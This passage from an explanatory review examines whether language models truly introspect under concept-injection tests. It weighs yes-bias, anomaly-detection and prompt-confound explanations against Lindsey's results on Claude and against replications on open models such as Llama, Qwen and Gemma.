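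Rivera and Africa nevertheless conclude that training redirected an existing process instead of building a new one. In the trained model, later layers turn the traces of different injected concepts towards one shared direction that triggers a report. Before this training, the model already transformed injected vectors in a similarly regular way, but towards a direction that did not trigger a report. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel caution in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that fine-tuning may install a mechanism for one task rather than reveal a general capacity. The 95.5% therefore measures how well a model can learn to detect injections, and is much weaker evidence of how well it could do so before training.

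## The case that the test measures something other than introspection

The explanations based on capability and on post-training both assume that a model passes Lindsey's test by noticing something about its own state. Several researchers doubt this. An injection might only make the model more likely to say yes, or the model might sense a disturbance and guess the word, or it might react the same way to anything odd, including an odd prompt. Each possibility would change the meaning of the ranking, in which Opus 4 and 4.1 come first.

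### A push towards "yes"

An injection alters the activity that produces the answer, so it could raise the probability of "yes" whatever the question. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, looked for this effect in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. They injected a concept while the model read a sentence, then asked whether it had detected an injected thought in that sentence. They compared the model's logits for YES and NO, the internal scores that determine each word's probability, rather than grading written answers.

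Without an injection, the score for YES was 3.96 lower than the score for NO. The strongest injection at the first layer narrowed the gap by 3.19. Counting any such narrowing as a detection gave an accuracy of 97.3%, against 50% by chance. But the same injection narrowed the gap by 3.22 for factual questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts for the two kinds of question were almost identical in size, with a correlation of 0.999. The apparent detection was therefore just a general shift towards answering yes.

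Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) report the same correlation in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, but for the same model and range of settings, so their result adds little independent evidence. *Introspection or entropy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar comparison with factual questions and argues that current open models meet neither the internality nor the metacognitive criterion.

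The push in Llama was weaker than the 97.3% suggests. After the strongest injection, the score for NO was still 0.77 higher on average than the score for YES. If YES and NO were the only possible answers, the probability of YES would have risen from about 2% to about 32%. The push also appeared only at the earliest layers tested. From layer 8 onwards, injection on average moved the model slightly towards NO, whereas Opus 4.1 does best with injections about two thirds of the way through its layers. However, the researchers scaled their vectors differently from Lindsey, so stronger injections at Llama's later layers might have had a different effect.

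Lindsey found no such bias in Opus 4.1 when he asked it 20 unrelated yes-or-no questions. He also considered whether the model says yes only because doing so lets it talk about bread. When he changed the prompt so that the model could mention the concept without claiming to detect it, Opus 4.1 still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials, close to the 20% in the main test.

These controls would miss a bias that appears only when the question mentions injected thoughts. Lederman and Mahowald also found little general bias when they asked their large open models plain factual questions. But when they asked Qwen3-235B questions closer to the real test, injections at many layers made it say that another model had received an injected thought as often as it said this about itself.

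Even at layer 30, where the two rates differed clearly, Qwen said in 29% of trials at strength 6 that it felt as though it had hands. It also answered yes in 16.3% of coherent trials when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It gave both answers less often than it reported injected thoughts of its own. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that Qwen does detect injections at such layers, but that the bias accounts for some of its yes answers.

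Other evidence counts against a pure bias toward saying yes. Macar and colleagues found that no single "yes" direction explains Gemma's answers, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that injection shifted Qwen's answers to unrelated questions less than its answers about injection. Even Llama 3.1 8B did well on tasks where saying yes doesn't help. In Hahami and colleagues' tests, it was up to 88% accurate at identifying which of ten sentences had an injection, and up to 83% accurate at identifying which of two sentences had the stronger one. Both abilities disappeared when the injection came after about layer 10. The researchers attribute this to the model needing enough remaining layers to turn the disturbance into an answer before the signal fades.

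If Claude's answers were explained by a bias toward saying yes, the ranking would reflect how easily an injection makes each model say yes. A lack of false positives wouldn't rule this out, because control trials contain no injection. Lindsey's other controls make a general bias unlikely in Opus 4.1. If the bias affected only the weaker models, their scores would be too high and Opus 4.1's true lead would be larger than it appears.

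### Noticing a disturbance without knowing its content

Lederman and Mahowald argue that the models they tested can tell that something unusual has happened but not what it is. They injected 821 concepts in more than 61,000 trials on Qwen3-235B and 26,000 on Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model gave a false positive, although there were only 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. At its best layer, Llama reported an injected thought in 31.7% of coherent answers but named the right concept in only 12.9%. Qwen showed a similar gap.

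Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses about the injected concept, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The other wrong guesses tended to be concrete words with pleasant associations. A model with partial access to an injected "bread" might be expected to guess something related, such as "toast". Qwen may instead be falling back on a default, since it answers "apple" with 97% probability when asked simply to "Name a word". But the test's wording alone does not produce this default. Without an injection, the probability of "apple" never rose above 0.014% at any layer.

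On this account, the model often names the right concept only because the ongoing injection makes it likely to say that word. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before Qwen began its answer, correct naming dropped sharply, but detection did not. Correct names also tended to appear later in the answer than wrong guesses, as if the injection took time to override the model's default guess.

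In another experiment, they replaced the scripted "Ok" with the concept word, so that the model appeared to have said a word such as "Bread" for no reason. This raised correct naming in Qwen by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4. Naming improved more than detection at every layer in both models, which suggests that the two depend on partly separate processes. The stray word alone caused no false positives.

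Results from Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that some information about the injected concept does reach the model's answer. They tried to work out from their smaller Qwen model's responses which of nine concepts they had injected earlier. They recovered up to 1.36 bits of information, 43% of what perfect identification would give. The model detected injections better under prompts where they recovered more information. Lederman and Mahowald object that an earlier injection can make a word more likely whether or not the model recognises the concept.

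They still regard detection without content as introspection, and compare it to an influential 1977 theory of human self-knowledge by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. On their reading of that theory, people notice that something unusual is happening in their minds but make up an account of what it is. By Lindsey's criteria, a model's claim that something is unusual could be accurate, grounded and internal even if its claim about bread were a guess.

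If the same is true of Claude, the success rate mixes the ability to detect an injection with the ability to name the injected word. It would rank a model too low if the model often detects injections but rarely says the word, and too high if it says the word readily. Choosing a layer by success rate could also miss the layer where a model detects injections best, since Qwen's best layer for detection was much earlier than its best layer for naming. Ranking the Claude models by detection rate minus false positive rate would show whether Opus 4 and 4.1 still lead.

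### An altered state or an odd prompt

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel accept that models detect something but question what it is. Lindsey's test has only normal trials and trials with an injection, so "someone changed my activity" and "my state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. A success rate therefore cannot show which one the model is reporting.

To test whether models detect interventions specifically or anything unusual, the researchers added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt alone pushes the model towards a concept, without any change to its internal activity. A model that specifically detects interventions should report no injection in these trials. Four open models frequently mistook them for injections, even when told to distinguish prompting from injection. The researchers conclude that the models' reports track unusual states in general.

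They propose two conditions for strong introspection. The first is privileged access, which means the report must depend on something the input alone does not reveal. Concept injection meets this condition by design, but some other tests do not. In one earlier experiment, models had to predict labels that described how strongly their activity favoured a known fact over a contradictory claim in the prompt. Gemma 3 27B predicted labels about the known fact with 48% accuracy. A simple classifier reached 57% using only the initial representations of the two entities, such as France and Rome, so the model could have succeeded without introspecting.

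The second condition, which is much like Lindsey's fourth criterion, is that the model represents its own state as a state. A high success rate cannot establish this. As Singh and colleagues point out, a model could follow a simple rule and report tampering whenever its activity exceeded some threshold. It would catch many injections without monitoring its state in the relevant sense. Lindsey's tests with random vectors are evidence against that rule for Opus 4.1, but a more selective rule could still explain the results. Passing the gaslight test would not be enough to meet the second condition either.

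*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* argues that detecting an anomaly can be a form of introspection. It counts the detection of an internal change as introspective if the report is grounded and internal and does not directly translate the change into an answer. The researchers injected a concept at one of ten words in a fixed text and asked three open models to give its position or answer "none". When they wrote the concept word into the text instead of injecting it, the models rarely picked out its position. The models could therefore tell an injected concept from a visible word, although a single stray word is less odd than a prompt designed to imitate an injection.

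The researchers also found that small groups of "gate heads" in the middle layers influence whether a model reports a change, while one or two "router heads" in a later layer influence where it locates the change. When they gave the two groups signals from injections at different positions, the model's answer usually matched the position signaled to the router heads. This supports a division between detecting a change and describing it, but it does not show that either group represents the model's state as a state.

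Confusion between injections and odd prompts would not change Claude's scores, because Lindsey used the same text with and without injection, but it would change how to interpret them. Opus 4 and 4.1 might lead because they are better at noticing when something does not fit its context, whether the cause is an injection or a strange prompt. That would be consistent with a link between the scores and general capability, but it would be weaker evidence that more capable models are better at monitoring themselves.

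### Shiller's reproduction across many models

Shiller repeated the experiments on a wide range of models and tested how much alternatives to introspection could explain. He describes the combined results as "fairly messy". He thinks other factors can explain much of the apparent access to internal states and generally weaken the case for introspection, but that the evidence does not yet allow a firm conclusion.

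He also examined how accurate answers relate to models' habit of denying that they have mental states. Lederman and Mahowald found signs in the open models they tested that such denials can hide a detection. In trials where the models denied detecting anything, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher in the middle layers than it was without an injection, then fell in the last layers. Injection lowered the ratio for unrelated questions whose answer was obviously no, so a general push towards "yes" does not explain the rise.

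Shiller argues that researchers with access to closed models bear the burden of proof, on the premise that we should not presume current training methods produce introspection. If open models behave much like Claude and simpler explanations account for much of their behaviour, the same behaviour in Claude is weak evidence of introspection. Someone who thought training was likely to produce introspection would require less evidence.

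Lindsey's controls with random vectors and unrelated questions provide some evidence against explanations other than introspection for Opus 4.1. It would be most useful to add the controls that cast doubt on introspection in open models, such as asking an injected Claude whether another model has an injected thought and testing it with gaslight prompts. Running them on all nine models would also show whether the same explanation applies to every model in the ranking.

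### Size and ability in open models

Open models offer a partial check on the claim that introspection grows with capability, since researchers can compare different sizes from the same family. In the fine-tuning study, Hahami and colleagues compared three Llama models and three Gemma models with 1 to 26 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The models had to find the disturbed sentence or pick the stronger injection, tasks they could not solve just by being pushed towards answering yes.

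The ability appeared at 2 to 3 billion parameters and generally improved with model size. When choosing among five sentences, the 3-billion-parameter Llama reached a best accuracy of about 65% and the 8-billion one about 88%, while the 1-billion model did no better than chance. On one version of the strength comparison, the Gemma models reached about 85%, 90% and 95%, from smallest to largest.

The trend looks weaker in the ten-sentence version, where chance is 10%. The last column shows each model's accuracy after the researchers trained it on examples of the task.

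| Llama model | Best setting, untrained | Average over settings, untrained | Average over settings, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 15.4% | 9.6% | 60.6% |
| 3 billion | 100% | 14.4% | 34.7% |
| 8 billion | 100% | 16.8% | 28.3% |

The two larger models tie at their best settings, and their averages differ by only 2.4 points. After training, the order reverses and the smallest model does best. The researchers also report that training on this task raised the 1-billion-parameter model's average on the strength comparison from 30.2% to 52.2%. But chance on the strength comparison is 50%, so the improvement is modest evidence of a general introspective skill.

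Accuracy has no simple relationship with size across model families. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Qwen3-4B found the injected position in 54.5% of trials and Llama 3.1 8B in 44.3%, while Gemma 3 12B did best, with 66.0%. Llama was also less accurate than the smaller Qwen when nothing was injected, correctly answering "none" in 62.8% of trials compared with 89.4%.

The same is true of much larger models. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiments, Qwen3-235B detected injections at its best layer in 53.9% of coherent answers, compared with 31.7% for Llama 3.1 405B, but correct naming peaked at about the same level in both. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, another LessWrong post, reports a null result when the model had to both detect the injection and name the concept. Lederman and Mahowald did find some correct naming in this model, but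 that may have been because they ran many trials and searched more widely, which could reveal a rare ability that a smaller test would miss.

Size may therefore help within a family, especially among very small models, but differences in training and architecture can outweigh it. The within-family results give some support to Lindsey's claim about capability, but they provide little evidence about the differences between Opus 4.1 and the other Claude models, because these are not versions of one model at different sizes.

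### Thoughts that nobody injected

Lindsey concedes that concept injection is artificial. A model that fails to report an injected concept such as "bread" might still report its ordinary states accurately. A model that does report it might be relying on a mechanism that detects large disturbances but is useless for noticing a normal train of thought. His experiment with prefilled words comes closer to normal use, but his evidence that models consult their earlier activity also comes from injecting concepts.

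Anthropic's July 2026 paper on a global workspace offers a way to study states that arise on their own. According to Bergmann (2026), in *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI*, an article from IBM, the paper likens patterns in part of Claude's activity, the "J-space", to one prominent model of conscious thought. It introduces a technique, the J-lens, for examining these patterns. Many readers took the analogy as a claim that Claude is conscious, which Bergmann says is a misreading.

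With the J-lens, researchers can look for concepts that a model is ready to put into words without injecting any. The paper's experiment on thinking about a concept while copying text also needed no injection, but it measured the models' activity, not the accuracy of their reports about it. To test that accuracy directly, researchers could give a model an ordinary task, use the J-lens to find concepts that appear in its activity but not in its text, and then ask the model what it had been thinking about.

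Even a close match would not solve the problem in Lindsey's "love" example, because a model could name the right concept just from an impulse to say it. The test would also need questions that a model could not answer from that impulse alone, such as whether the concept was present before the model read a given sentence. If the Claude models ranked differently on those questions than on injected thoughts, the lead of Opus 4 and 4.1 would partly reflect how they handle an artificial disturbance.
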